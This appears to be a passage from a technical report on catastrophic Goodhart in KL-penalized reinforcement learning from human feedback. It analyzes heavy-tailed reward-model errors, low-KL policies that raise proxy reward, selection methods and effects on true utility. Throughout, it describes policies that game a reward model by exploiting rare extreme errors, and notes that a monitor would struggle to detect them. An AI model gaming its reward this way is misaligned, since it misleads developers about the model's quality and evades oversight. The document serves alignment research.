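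Agrawal and Horel (2021) showed in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* that changing a quantity's mean by a given amount, up or down, requires some minimum KL divergence if and only if the quantity's MGF is finite on an interval around zero. They call quantities with this property subexponential, although in probability theory the word usually refers to a class of heavy-tailed distributions.

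They also proved that whenever the property fails, some policy at a finite KL divergence from the base policy has no finite average for the quantity. An example is easy to construct for Weibull scores with shape ½. Let P have the Pareto density 1/u² for u ≥ 1, which has an infinite mean. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

√u − 1.5 log u + log 2.

Under P, √u has an average of 2 and log u an average of 1, so the KL divergence is 2 − 1.5 + 0.69, or 1.19 nats. The KL divergence of the same P from a standard lognormal is only 0.92 nats. From an exponential distribution it is infinite, because the log-ratio then includes a term proportional to u, whose average under P is infinite.

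A policy that draws its score from P with probability 1/1000 and otherwise follows the base policy has at most a thousandth of P's KL divergence, or 0.0012 nats, because KL divergence is convex. Its expected score is still infinite, and so is its penalized objective at every β.

An infinite mean can still have little visible effect, because the infinity comes from outputs too rare to appear in a run of, say, a million. About a thousand of those million outputs would come from P, and they would usually raise the average score by less than 0.01.

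### From scores to language-model policies

Theorem 1 concerns distributions of scores, but a language model chooses tokens. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the result to settings where each action has a deterministic effect and the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions, because choosing a token always appends it to the text and the reward model scores the finished text.

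The proof first reweights whole outputs, multiplying the base probability of each output that scores above t by (c/t)/p and that of every other output by (1 − c/t)/(1 − p). The scores then have exactly the distribution from Theorem 1.

Working with outputs instead of scores adds no KL divergence. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over outputs equals the divergence between their score distributions plus the average divergence between their conditional distributions over outputs with the same score. The reweighting factor depends only on the score, so outputs with equal scores keep their relative odds and the second term is zero.

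Finally, the proof turns the distribution over outputs into a policy that writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, the policy samples the next token from its conditional distribution under the reweighted distribution. The product of these conditional probabilities over an output is the output's reweighted probability. The KL divergence over outputs is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so if the total is small, the average divergence per token is small too.

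For example, suppose just one output scores above t. It has 43 tokens, and the base policy gives each of them probability 0.1, so the whole output has probability 10⁻⁴³. The new policy has to produce this output once in 10,000 times. It chooses the first token with probability 0.1001, close to the base policy's 0.1. The probability rises to 0.18 for the fourth token, 0.55 for the fifth, 0.92 for the sixth and more than 0.99 for each one after that. The new policy differs sharply from the base policy only after opening tokens that are already rare, and the total KL divergence is 0.0089 nats.

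The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. Computing the policy's token probabilities would require knowing how likely each partial text is to end in an extreme score. Kwa and colleagues describe their low-KL policies as one family among many that score well. They think training with a fixed β would more likely drive both the reward and the KL divergence toward infinity. Their theorem does not determine how that would affect true utility V.

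The condition on actions also matters because, in an environment with chance events, a policy controls its actions but not their outcomes, so it may be unable to produce the reweighted distribution.

### Selecting among many scores

The same failure appears when someone selects one candidate from a list by its score. The natural measure here is mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the choice and the scores and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier bound by Russo and Zou for independent σ-sub-Gaussian scores with mean zero. If the mutual information is I, the expected score of the selected candidate is at most σ√(2I), which has the same square-root form as the limit for sub-Gaussian rewards.

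Zhang and colleagues show that no such bound survives for Weibull scores with shape k below one. In their example there are n independent scores. With probability ε the selector takes the highest, and otherwise it picks a candidate at random. Given the scores, the top candidate's chance of selection is (n − 1)ε + 1 times what it would be under random choice, and every other candidate's chance is 1 − ε times as large. The mutual information is therefore

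((n − 1)/n)(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) + (((n − 1)ε + 1)/n) log((n − 1)ε + 1).

For large n and small ε, this is roughly ε log n. Zhang and colleagues set ε = c/log n for a constant c, which keeps the mutual information bounded as n grows. But the expected maximum of n Weibull scores grows in proportion to (log n)^(1/k). The selector takes the maximum with probability c/log n, so its expected score grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/k − 1). The numbers for k = ½ and c = 1 are as follows.

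| Number of candidates | Mutual information (nats) | Expected score of the selected candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.59 | 10.1 |
| 10⁶ | 0.74 | 17.0 |
| 10¹² | 0.84 | 30.8 |

A random choice would have an expected score of 2. The mutual information never goes much above 1 nat, so if the scores were sub-Gaussian, the bound would stay near 1.4σ however long the list became.

As in Theorem 1, the expected reward grows faster than the KL divergence. Always choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates would give a divergence of log n nats and an expected score of about (log n)², and doing so only occasionally keeps the total divergence small. The score grows slowly with n, though, and going from a thousand candidates to a trillion raises it only about 16-fold.

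### Guarantees that assume light tails

Recent guarantees for learning with a KL penalty rely on assumptions that rule out this failure. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among K actions and sees a noisy reward each time. The learner's regret is the total amount by which its penalized objective falls short of the best possible value. Over T rounds, the regret grows roughly as (K/β) log²T if the penalty is strong enough. If the penalty is weak, the regret grows roughly as √(KT log T), much as it would with no penalty.

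These results assume that each action's mean reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1. The first assumption means that Z is at most exp(1/β), so the objective always has a maximum. The second means that the average of N observations of an action quickly approaches the action's mean reward, so the algorithm can account for the remaining uncertainty with a margin proportional to 1/√N.

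The noise in this problem averages out when the learner repeats an action, but the error X in a proxy reward does not, because a reward model that overvalues an output overvalues it every time. A guarantee against light-tailed noise therefore does not protect against heavy-tailed error, for which the limits on the mean reward matter more.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, come closer to the problem of reward error. They let the learner use a class of reward models that may not contain the true reward function, and their regret bound includes a term for the mismatch. In the single-decision version, they measure the mismatch by the largest error of the best model in the class over all situations and actions. The models and the true reward lie between 0 and 1, so this error is at most 1.

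An error that never exceeds some value ζ can add at most ζ to any policy's expected reward, even without a KL penalty. Lognormal and Weibull errors have no upper bound, so no finite ζ gives this guarantee for them.

Harris and colleagues use their sub-Gaussian assumption to choose β. They imagine an agent that collects reward from a fine-tuned policy until a monitor watching the outputs detects that they do not come from the base policy. The base policy's mean reward μ is negative, so the agent has to depart from it to earn a positive expected reward. The agent's best policy is a tilted one, and the corresponding β equals the largest expected reward per nat of KL divergence that any policy can achieve. For sub-Gaussian rewards, this is at most σ²/(2|μ|).

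With a heavy-tailed reward no such β exists, because the policies from Theorem 1 get a fixed positive reward while their KL divergence tends to zero. These policies are also hard to detect. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm probability needs on average at least log(20)/KL outputs to detect a policy, which is about 3,000 for the Weibull policy with t = 10⁶. That policy produces a score above t only once in a million outputs.

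## Heavy-tailed, long-tailed and subexponential distributions

Long-tailed and subexponential distributions are two narrower classes of heavy-tailed distributions. Lognormal errors and Weibull errors with shape below 1 belong to all three classes, but some other heavy-tailed errors do not. The failure of the KL penalty requires only a heavy tail, whereas one of the main results about true utility requires subexponential error.

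### Definitions and order of inclusion

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent copies of X.

- X is heavy-tailed if the average of exp(θX) is infinite for every θ > 0.
- X is long-tailed if P(X > x) is positive for every x and, for each fixed y > 0, the ratio P(X > x + y)/P(X > x) tends to 1 as x grows. It is enough to check y = 1.
- A nonnegative X is subexponential if P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.

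If a long-tailed error exceeds a very high level x, it almost certainly exceeds x + 1. An exponential error with mean 1 that exceeds x has a 0.37 probability of exceeding x + 1, however high x is.

The 2 in the last definition is the smallest possible limit. The sum of two nonnegative errors exceeds x whenever either error does, which has a probability of nearly 2P(X > x) for large x. If X is subexponential, all other ways of exceeding x have negligible probability by comparison. For an exponential error with mean 1, they account for most of the probability when x is large, because the ratio is 1 + x. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, prove that the ratio for a nonnegative heavy-tailed X has a lower limit of 2, so such an X is subexponential whenever the ratio has a limit.

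Reward errors can be negative, and on the whole real line the ratio also tends to 2 for some light-tailed distributions. The usual remedy is to apply the definition to the larger of X and 0.

Every subexponential distribution is long-tailed. To see this for a nonnegative X, fix y and split the event X₁ + X₂ > x according to whether X₁ is above x, at most y, or in between. In the second case X₂ > x is enough for the sum to exceed x, and in the third case X₂ > x − y is enough. Hence

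P(X₁ + X₂ > x) ≥ P(X > x) + P(X ≤ y) P(X > x) + P(y < X ≤ x) P(X > x − y).

After we divide by P(X > x), the left side tends to 2 as x grows. If L is the upper limit of P(X > x − y)/P(X > x), then 2 ≥ 1 + P(X ≤ y) + P(X > y)L, which simplifies to L ≤ 1. The ratio is never below 1, so it tends to 1.

Every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. For any δ > 0 and large enough x, increasing x by 1 multiplies P(X > x) by at least exp(−δ), so the tail eventually shrinks no faster than exp(−δx). Since δ can be as small as we like, exp(θx) P(X > x) tends to infinity for every θ > 0, and the MGF is infinite at every such θ.

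### Branching processes, insurance and queues

V. P. Chistyakov introduced the subexponential class in 1964 in a paper on branching processes, which model populations whose members reproduce at random. Hazra (2011), in *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup*, credits the same paper with the other two classes and both inclusions. Teugels (1975), in *The Class of Subexponential Distributions*, derived further properties and applied them to renewal theory, the study of events that recur after random intervals. According to Hazra, the convention of reserving the name "subexponential" for this class comes from Teugels.

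Insurance gave the class one of its main uses. Suppose an insurer starts with capital u and faces independent claims of mean size μ that arrive at random times. Premiums come in at 1 + ρ times the average rate at which claims go out. Samorodnitsky and Sun (2015), in *Multivariate subexponential distributions and their applications*, review the classical result that, for large u, the probability of eventual ruin is approximately

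(1/(ρμ)) ∫ P(X > y) dy,

where X is the size of a claim and the integral runs from u to infinity. The result holds if the distribution with tail function (1/μ) ∫ P(X > y) dy, integrated from x to infinity, is itself subexponential. Ruin then typically comes from one enormous claim. Foss and colleagues treat insurance and the single-server queue together, because ruin and long waits both depend on the maximum of a random walk.

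### Lognormal and Weibull errors

For a Weibull error with shape k, the long-tail ratio at y = 1 is

P(X > x + 1)/P(X > x) = exp(x^k − (x + 1)^k).

The difference (x + 1)^k − x^k is at most kx^(k−1) when k is below 1. This bound tends to zero, so the ratio tends to 1.

For a lognormal error, moving from x to x + 1 raises ln x by about 1/x, so the threshold z = (ln x − μ)/σ for the underlying Gaussian rises by about 1/(σx). When z is large, raising the threshold by a small amount h reduces the Gaussian tail by a fraction of about zh. The tail function of X therefore falls by a fraction of about z/(σx), which is close to ln x/(σ²x), the same expression Lin obtains. This fraction tends to zero as x grows, for every σ, so lognormal errors are also long-tailed.

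| Error | Ratio at x = 10 | Ratio at x = 100 | Ratio at x = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | 0.857 | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| Standard lognormal | 0.774 | 0.953 | 0.9991 |

Subexponentiality is harder to check by hand, but Hazra gives a standard criterion due to Pitman. Define R(x) = −log P(X > x), called the hazard function, and let r(x) be its derivative, the hazard rate. If r eventually decreases to zero, X is subexponential whenever the integral of

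exp(x r(x) − R(x)) r(x)

over all positive x is finite. For the Weibull, R(x) = x^k and x r(x) = kx^k, so the integrand is kx^(k−1) exp(−(1 − k)x^k). Its integral is 1/(1 − k), which is finite for every shape below 1.

For the standard lognormal, R(x) is roughly (ln x)²/2 and r(x) roughly (ln x)/x, so for large x the integrand is roughly ln x · exp(−(ln x)²/2), which is integrable over that range. To avoid difficulties near zero, Hazra replaces the lognormal with a distribution that is easier to handle there and has almost the same tail. This works because if the ratio of two distributions' tail functions tends to a positive constant, either both distributions are subexponential or neither is.

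When a sum of independent subexponential errors is very large, one term usually makes up almost all of it. For n nonnegative errors, the probability that the sum exceeds a high level x is close to nP(X > x), as is the probability that the largest error exceeds x. If two Weibull errors with shape ½ add up to 100, the main factor in the density is exp(−√100) = exp(−10) when one error is close to 100, and exp(−2√50), or about exp(−14.1), when both are 50. With shape 2 the corresponding factors are exp(−10,000) and exp(−5,000), so the even split is far more likely, and with shape 1 all splits are equally likely. The approximation nP(X > x) may be accurate only when x is large. For two Weibull errors with shape ½, the ratio of P(X₁ + X₂ > x) to P(X > x) tends to 2, but it is about 2.3 at x = 100 and 2.02 at x = 10,000. Lin shows that for lognormals and heavy-tailed Weibulls this ratio exceeds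 2 by approximately twice the mean of X times the probability that an error above x is at most x + 1.

### Errors that belong to only some of the classes

Both inclusions are strict, as Passalidis (2025) notes in a review of the classes in *Multivariate strong subexponential distributions*. For example, the following error is heavy-tailed but not long-tailed. Suppose a faulty reward model adds N² to the score of an output that repeats a stock phrase N times, and the base policy repeats it at least n times with probability 2^(−n). The error X = N² has mean 3, variance 66 and finite higher moments. Its MGF at θ is the sum of 2^(−n−1) exp(θn²) over n = 0, 1, 2, …, which is infinite for every positive θ because θn² eventually outgrows n log 2.

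The tail function of this error halves at every perfect square. For example, X exceeds 99 with probability 1/1,024 and exceeds 100 with probability 1/2,048. The long-tail ratio equals ½ again at every later square, so it does not tend to 1. The error is therefore neither long-tailed nor subexponential.

Long-tailed distributions that are not subexponential were harder to find. Embrechts and Goldie (1980), in *On closure and factorization properties of subexponential and related distributions*, constructed one whose tail function falls from 1/n! to 1/(n + 1)! along a straight line starting at x = (n + 1)!, then stays flat until (n + 2)!. The sloping segments become long enough to make the distribution long-tailed, but they lengthen so slowly that the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) grows without limit at the ends of these segments.

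At the time, Embrechts and Goldie knew of only one other example, by Pitman. They had earlier expected tails of the form exp(−x/(log x)^b), with b between 0 and 1, to give simpler examples, but Pitman proved that these tails are subexponential for every positive b. A tail only slightly heavier than exponential can therefore be subexponential if it is smooth enough.

The Embrechts–Goldie distribution has an infinite mean because each flat stretch adds more to the mean than the one before. A similar construction keeps every moment finite. Let P(X > x) = exp(−R(x)), where R(xₙ) = √xₙ at widely spaced points x₁, x₂, …. From xₙ to 2xₙ, R rises with slope 1/n, and then it stays level until the next point, xₙ₊₁ = R(2xₙ)². The slopes tend to zero, so X is long-tailed. From x₁ on, R(x) is at least √(x/2), so all moments are finite.

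If x₁ = 100, then R(200) = 110 and x₂ = 12,100. R rises from 110 at 12,100 to 6,160 at 24,200. A single error exceeds 24,200 with probability exp(−6,160). Two errors both exceed 12,100 with probability exp(−220), and their sum is then above 24,200. A sum this large is therefore much more likely to come from two moderately large errors than from one very large error. The same happens at every later 2xₙ, so X is not subexponential.

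Adding two independent subexponential errors can also produce a sum that is not subexponential. Embrechts and Goldie left open whether this could happen, and Samorodnitsky and Sun cite a 1989 counterexample by Leslie. The sum is still long-tailed, however, so it has no MGF.

### Which class the KL failure requires

The proof with a capped reward used only an infinite MGF, so the penalized objective has no maximum for any heavy-tailed proxy reward. The construction of Kwa and colleagues, which gains a fixed amount of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, also requires a finite mean, because otherwise the base policy's expected proxy reward is already infinite. Neither argument requires the distribution to be long-tailed or subexponential.

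Kwa and colleagues define heavy tails slightly more narrowly than having no MGF, because they require exp(θx) P(X > x) to tend to infinity for every θ > 0. Foss and colleagues prove that a distribution has no MGF exactly when this product has an infinite upper limit for every θ > 0, meaning that it exceeds any given number at arbitrarily large x but may fall back in between. Hazra treats the two conditions as equivalent when defining heavy tails, although a theorem soon afterwards gives the correct condition with the upper limit.

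All long-tailed distributions meet the stricter condition. The squared count N² does too, because its tail function is at least 2^(−√x−1). A distribution with much larger gaps between its values can fail it. Let an error take only the values 10, 100, 10⁴, 10⁸ and so on, each the square of the one before, and let it exceed each value a with probability exp(−a). Then exp(x) P(X > x) equals 1 at every value a, so it does not tend to infinity. Just below the next value, a², the tail function is still exp(−a), or about exp(−√x), so for any fixed θ > 0, exp(θx) P(X > x) grows without bound there as a increases. The tail function never exceeds exp(−√x) for x above 10, so every moment is finite.

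The construction still works for such errors if we choose the thresholds carefully. With a total probability of c/t above a large threshold t, it raises the mean by at least about c, and its KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) log(1/P(U > t)).

Since U has no MGF, for each positive integer i there are arbitrarily large thresholds t at which exp(t/i) P(U > t) exceeds 1. At these thresholds, log(1/P(U > t)) is less than t/i, so the bound on the KL divergence is less than c/i. We can choose an increasing sequence of these thresholds, one for each i. Along this sequence, the KL divergence tends to zero while the gain stays near or above c. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues therefore holds for every distribution with a finite mean and no MGF.

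In the example with squared gaps, suitable thresholds lie just below the possible scores. For c = 1, the KL divergence is about 0.009 nats at t = 9,999 and 0.0001 nats at t = 10⁸ − 1, and the mean rises by about 1 in both cases. At t = 10,000, the divergence is about 1 nat, and the mean rises by about 10,000 because the next possible score is 10⁸.

These conditions concern the tail function, which can decay quickly even when the density does not. Foss and colleagues describe a density that equals 1 on an interval of width 2^(−n) starting at each positive whole number n, and 0 elsewhere. Its peaks never get lower, but they narrow exponentially, so the distribution is light-tailed.

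### Two meanings of "subexponential"

In the literature on concentration inequalities, which bound how far random quantities stray from their means, "sub-exponential" means nearly the opposite. A variable is sub-exponential in this sense if its tails are at most a constant times exp(−cx) for some positive c. Such a variable has a finite MGF near zero, which is the safe case for the KL penalty. Agrawal and Horel use the word this way. Under this definition, a guarantee for "sub-exponential rewards" excludes lognormal errors and Weibull errors with shape below 1.

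"Sub-Weibull", like "sub-exponential" in the concentration sense, bounds the tails only from above. With shape 2 it means sub-Gaussian, and with shape 1 it means sub-exponential.

| Error | Subexponential (heavy-tailed sense) | Sub-exponential (concentration sense) | Sub-Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | no | yes | for shapes up to 2 |
| Exponential | no | yes | for shapes up to 1 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | yes | no | for shapes up to ½ |
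| Lognormal | yes | no | for no shape |

A paper's definition of "subexponential" usually shows which sense it uses, but the presence or absence of a hyphen is not a reliable guide. A ratio that tends to 2, or a citation of Chistyakov or Teugels, points to the heavy-tailed sense. An upper bound on the MGF, a "ψ₁ norm" or a mention of Bernstein's inequality points to the light-tailed sense. If the definition is missing, the reader can check whether the paper counts the exponential distribution as an example, since it qualifies only in the light-tailed sense. Hazra mentions a looser usage in which "subexponential" covers every heavy-tailed distribution. The meaning of "heavy-tailed" varies too. Some writers reserve it for distributions with an infinite variance or some other infinite moment, which would exclude the lognormal.

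## What happens to true utility

Proxy reward is U = V + X, so a gain in it could come from true utility V, the error X or both. Even when proxy reward is unbounded, what happens to V depends on the tail of V, any dependence between V and X, and whether training fixes β or the KL divergence.

### A small KL divergence limits the change in V

Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues shows that if a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the quantity's mean, and the rise in the mean tends to zero as the divergence does. An exponential tilt achieves a given rise in the mean with the least KL divergence, and the mean of a light-tailed quantity stays finite under a small enough tilt.

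If V is sub-Gaussian, the square-root limit on sub-Gaussian rewards also applies to V. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states that limit for changes in both directions, so the mean of a Gaussian V with standard deviation s can rise or fall by at most s√(2 KL(P‖Q)).

For somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. If V is exponential with mean 1, for example, the bound is √(2 KL) + KL.

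When scores are Weibull with shape ½, the threshold construction can raise the expected proxy reward by about 100 at a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats by making very high scores slightly more common. If true utility V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, its mean can rise or fall by at most 0.045 at that divergence, so almost all of the gain is error, and any harm to true utility is also small. This is catastrophic Goodhart, and the argument allows any dependence between the error X and V.

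The bound only weakly constrains V for policies far from the base policy. At 28 nats it allows V to move by 7.5 standard deviations in either direction.

### Fixed β and a fixed KL budget

Suppose that X and V are independent. To make sure that a maximizer exists, remove all errors above a cap T from the base policy and rescale the remaining probabilities. The tilting factor is then a product,

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) exp(X/β),

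so the tilted policy keeps X and V independent and tilts each with strength 1/β. If V is Gaussian with standard deviation s, its mean rises by s²/β. The distribution of X does not enter this result, so the gain in V is the same for every error tail and every cap.

A KL budget changes the outcome. The best policy is still an exponential tilt, as Mroueh notes, but β is now whatever value uses up the budget. If V and X are independent, their KL divergences add, and the sum counts toward the budget. The table compares the two rules for a standard Gaussian V and a lognormal X with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

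| Cap on X | Rule | Resulting β | Mean of X | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no error | β = 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | β = 10 | 10 | 989 | 28 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | β = 10 | 10 | 9,990 | 49 | 0.1 |
| no error | budget of 1 nat | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | budget of 1 nat | 41 | 44 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | budget of 1 nat | 232 | 239 | 1 | 0.004 |

With β fixed at 10, the error raises the KL divergence from 0.005 to 28 nats or more but leaves the gain in V at 0.1. With a budget of 1 nat and a cap of 1,000, the gain in V is less than 2% of what it would be without error. Only 0.0003 nats go toward improving V, and the rest raises the share of outputs with errors near the cap to about one in 22. With a higher cap, errors yield more reward per nat, and the gain in V shrinks further.

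The gain at fixed β is also fragile. With a cap of 1,000, the maximum of the objective is about 707, and tilting V contributes only 0.05 of it. A training run could therefore come within 0.01% of the maximum by tilting only X, without improving V at all. Without a cap, policies can make the objective arbitrarily large whether V rises, falls or stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues expect training with a fixed β to send both the reward and the KL divergence to infinity, and they think V could then grow without limit too. The capped calculation is less encouraging, because a Gaussian V gains only s²/β however high the cap is.

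They are more pessimistic about a KL budget, including the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. In their toy model, a policy can change the quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors and how large those errors are. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, giving up quality reduces it less than exploiting errors less often does.

A rough calculation for Weibull errors with shape ½ supports this. Errors of size x take about √x nats each, so a nat used on them adds about √x of reward. Raising a standard Gaussian V by q takes q²/2 nats, so the next nat adds reward at a rate of about 1/q. The two rates are equal at q = 1/√x, which is 0.01 when the policy can reach errors of 10,000.

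Kwa and colleagues also consider an objective that passes the expected proxy reward through a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, before subtracting the KL penalty. Once that function is close to its maximum, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing its KL divergence. V therefore stays close to its base value under every near-optimal policy.

### Independent light-tailed error

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues covers the favorable case, in which the expected V of the optimal policy tends to infinity as β tends to zero. It assumes that X and V are independent and light-tailed, that V has no upper bound, and that U has a continuous distribution. The factorization gives a short proof, because V is tilted with strength 1/β, and strengthening the tilt moves V's mean toward the top of its range.

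This limit requires a tilted policy to exist for every small β, and a light-tailed error does not guarantee that. If X is exponential with mean 1, β has to stay above 1. As β falls toward 1, the mean of X grows without limit, while the mean of a standard Gaussian V rises by at most 1. The theorem therefore needs an MGF that is finite for every θ, as it is for Gaussian errors.

### Selecting outputs above a threshold

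Kwa and colleagues also study optimization by selection, which keeps only outputs with U at or above a threshold t. Best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N samples, behaves similarly. The results for threshold selection first appeared in a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, and later became Theorems 5 and 6 of the paper.

If X and V are independent, the density of V among the selected outputs is proportional to

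f(v) P(X ≥ t − v),

where f is the density of V under the base policy. An output with a higher V needs less help from error to reach the threshold, so the second factor never decreases as v rises. Selection therefore cannot push the expected V below its base value.

Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the expected V returns to its base value as t grows:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
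- For some p above 1, t^p P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero.

The main reason is that subexponential errors are long-tailed. For any fixed v, the ratio of P(X ≥ t − v) to P(X ≥ t) approaches 1 as the threshold t rises, so selection at high thresholds hardly favors a higher V. To turn this into a proof, Kwa and colleagues choose a slowly growing function h(t) and split the values of V into four ranges.

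| Range of V | Why it does not change the limit |
|---|---|
| below −h(t) | V has a finite mean, so this range contributes less and less |
| between −h(t) and h(t) | the tail of X is too flat to change the relative odds of these values |
| between h(t) and t − h(t) | X must also be large, and two fairly large values are much rarer than one extreme error |
| above t − h(t) | V has a much lighter tail than X, so it almost never gets this high |

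The third range is where the proof needs a subexponential X and not just a long-tailed one.

Theorem 6 covers errors for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero, as it does for Gaussian errors. If V is independent of X and has a finite mean but no upper bound, its expected value among selected outputs then tends to infinity as the threshold rises. This happens because, for any level c, outputs with V below c need an error at least 1 larger to reach the threshold than outputs with V above c + 1. Errors that much larger become vanishingly rare by comparison, so the first group's share of selected outputs vanishes relative to the second's.

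The next table gives the expected V among selected outputs when V is standard Gaussian and independent of the error.

| Error | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 5.1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Standard lognormal | 0.27 | 0.048 | 0.0009 |

Neither theorem covers exponential errors, where V settles at a fixed level. The values in the last two rows fall toward zero, the base mean of V. V also starts at that mean when the threshold is very low and is higher in between, so some moderate threshold is best.

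*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives all these outcomes from one formula, assuming that V is bounded and the error is independent of it. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density eventually falls. As the score increases, the expected V of outputs with that score tends to the mean of V with each output weighted by e^(λV). For Gaussian errors, λ is infinite and expected V tends to its maximum. For Laplace errors, λ is finite. If half of all outputs are correct (V = 1), the rest are incorrect (V = 0), and the Laplace error has scale 1, about 73% of outputs with extreme scores are correct. For lognormal errors and Weibull-type errors with shape below 1, λ is zero and expected V tends to its mean over all outputs.

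These results also settle a question left open by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. For a utility uniform between 0 and 1 and an independent lognormal error, their numerical calculations showed expected utility rising, falling and then rising again to a new high. They had no proof of this pattern and warned that the numerics might be unreliable. Theorem 5 applies here, so expected utility must eventually return to ½, whatever happens at moderate thresholds.

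A reader of the forum post objected that "catastrophic" is the wrong word for an outcome no worse than the starting point. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill entirely, and that a model no better aligned than its base model is a bad result for its developer.

### Heavy-tailed utility

If V is also heavy-tailed, Theorem 2 does not apply, and a small KL divergence does not limit how far V can rise. If V has a heavy lower tail, it can also fall without limit. A policy can combine a rare, large error with an even rarer disaster and still have a high expected proxy reward and a tiny KL divergence.

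When X and V are independent, their capped versions each receive the same tilt at fixed β. If V had the same lognormal distribution as X in the earlier example, with the same cap of 1,000, a β of 10 would raise both means to about 989.

Threshold selection favors large values of whichever variable has the heavier tail, the error X or the true utility V. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives an example in which the density of X falls like exp(−2√x) and that of V like exp(−v^0.8). Both are heavy-tailed, but V has the lighter tail, so as the threshold rises, the expected value of V increases at first and then returns to its base mean. If V's tail is sufficiently heavier than X's, selection favors large values of V instead.

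El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that for power laws, too, the outcome depends on the relative tails. When the error has the heavier tail, utility and proxy become negatively correlated among the top-scoring candidates. In one of their examples, however, where the error is small compared with the spread in utility, the harm appears only when the selector keeps about one candidate in four million.

### Dependence between error and utility

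Independence is a strong assumption for a learned reward, since unusual outputs may be both bad and hard to score. To see how dependence matters, start from the policy P_V that training would produce if the reward were V itself. Training on U instead multiplies the probabilities of P_V by a further factor proportional to exp(X/β). If both policies exist, the resulting change in expected utility is

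Cov(V, exp(X/β)) / E[exp(X/β)],

with the covariance and the average taken under P_V. The change is zero under independence and negative if large errors tend to accompany low utility. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that an exponential tilt of the gap between the two rewards governs the loss of true reward.

In the simplest case, V and X are jointly Gaussian. If V has variance s² and its covariance with X is c, the tilted policy changes the mean of V by (s² + c)/β, which is negative when c is below −s². For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and c is −1.5, the mean of V falls by 0.5/β.

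*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies threshold selection for correlated Gaussians and finds that V grows in proportion to the threshold whatever the correlation. However, it assumes that V has a larger variance than X. This rules out a covariance below −s², as in the example above, where the expected V of selected outputs falls by about a quarter of the threshold.

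Dependence can do harm even if the error averages zero at every level of utility. Suppose 90% of the base policy's outputs are acceptable, with V = 1, and 10% are harmful, with V = −1. The errors are Gaussian with mean zero, but their standard deviation is 1 for acceptable outputs and 2 for harmful ones. After tilting, the odds of harmful to acceptable outputs are

(1/9) exp(−2/β + 3/(2β²)).

The share of acceptable outputs rises to 94% at β = 1, then drops to 55% at β = ½ and 0.5% at β = ⅓. The difference in V contributes to the exponent in proportion to 1/β and the difference in error variance in proportion to 1/β², so the variance difference dominates once β is small. Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding result for best-of-N selection. With Gaussian errors, V tends to the utility level at which the errors vary most, even if that is the worst level.

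Kwa and colleagues use a similar example to show that an unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough for Theorem 6. V is standard Gaussian, and X is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If X had variance 4 everywhere and were independent of V, selection would raise V without limit. Making the proxy exact for outputs with V above 1 removes this gain, because error can no longer raise their proxy reward. The paper gives the limit of V as 0, but it should be 1, since outputs near V = 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. The paper is still correct that V stays bounded.

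When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on V, selecting for high scores can push V to the bottom of its range. In one case of an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, V is exponential with mean 1, and an output with utility v has an error above x with probability exp(−v(x² − 1)) for x ≥ 1. The error is light-tailed at every positive v, but its tail decays more slowly as v approaches zero. Averaged over all outputs, the probability of an error above x is 1/x², a power law. Outputs with very high scores therefore usually have very low utility, and those that score above 100 have an average V of about 0.0001.

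In the same family of examples, a lighter overall error tail makes V fall faster, the opposite of what one might expect from the independent case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which V falls to minus infinity even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V. The error in their case follows a power law whose tail is heavier for worse outputs. Checking the mean and variance of the error at each level of V would not reveal the risk of this fall.

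### Prediction without independence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing a learned reward too far reduces true utility. According to Kwa and colleagues' theory, this decline should not occur when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, yet the open reward models they examined appeared light-tailed. They suggest that error and true utility are dependent because policies optimized for high error activate features of the reward model that are bad for true utility. They also allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

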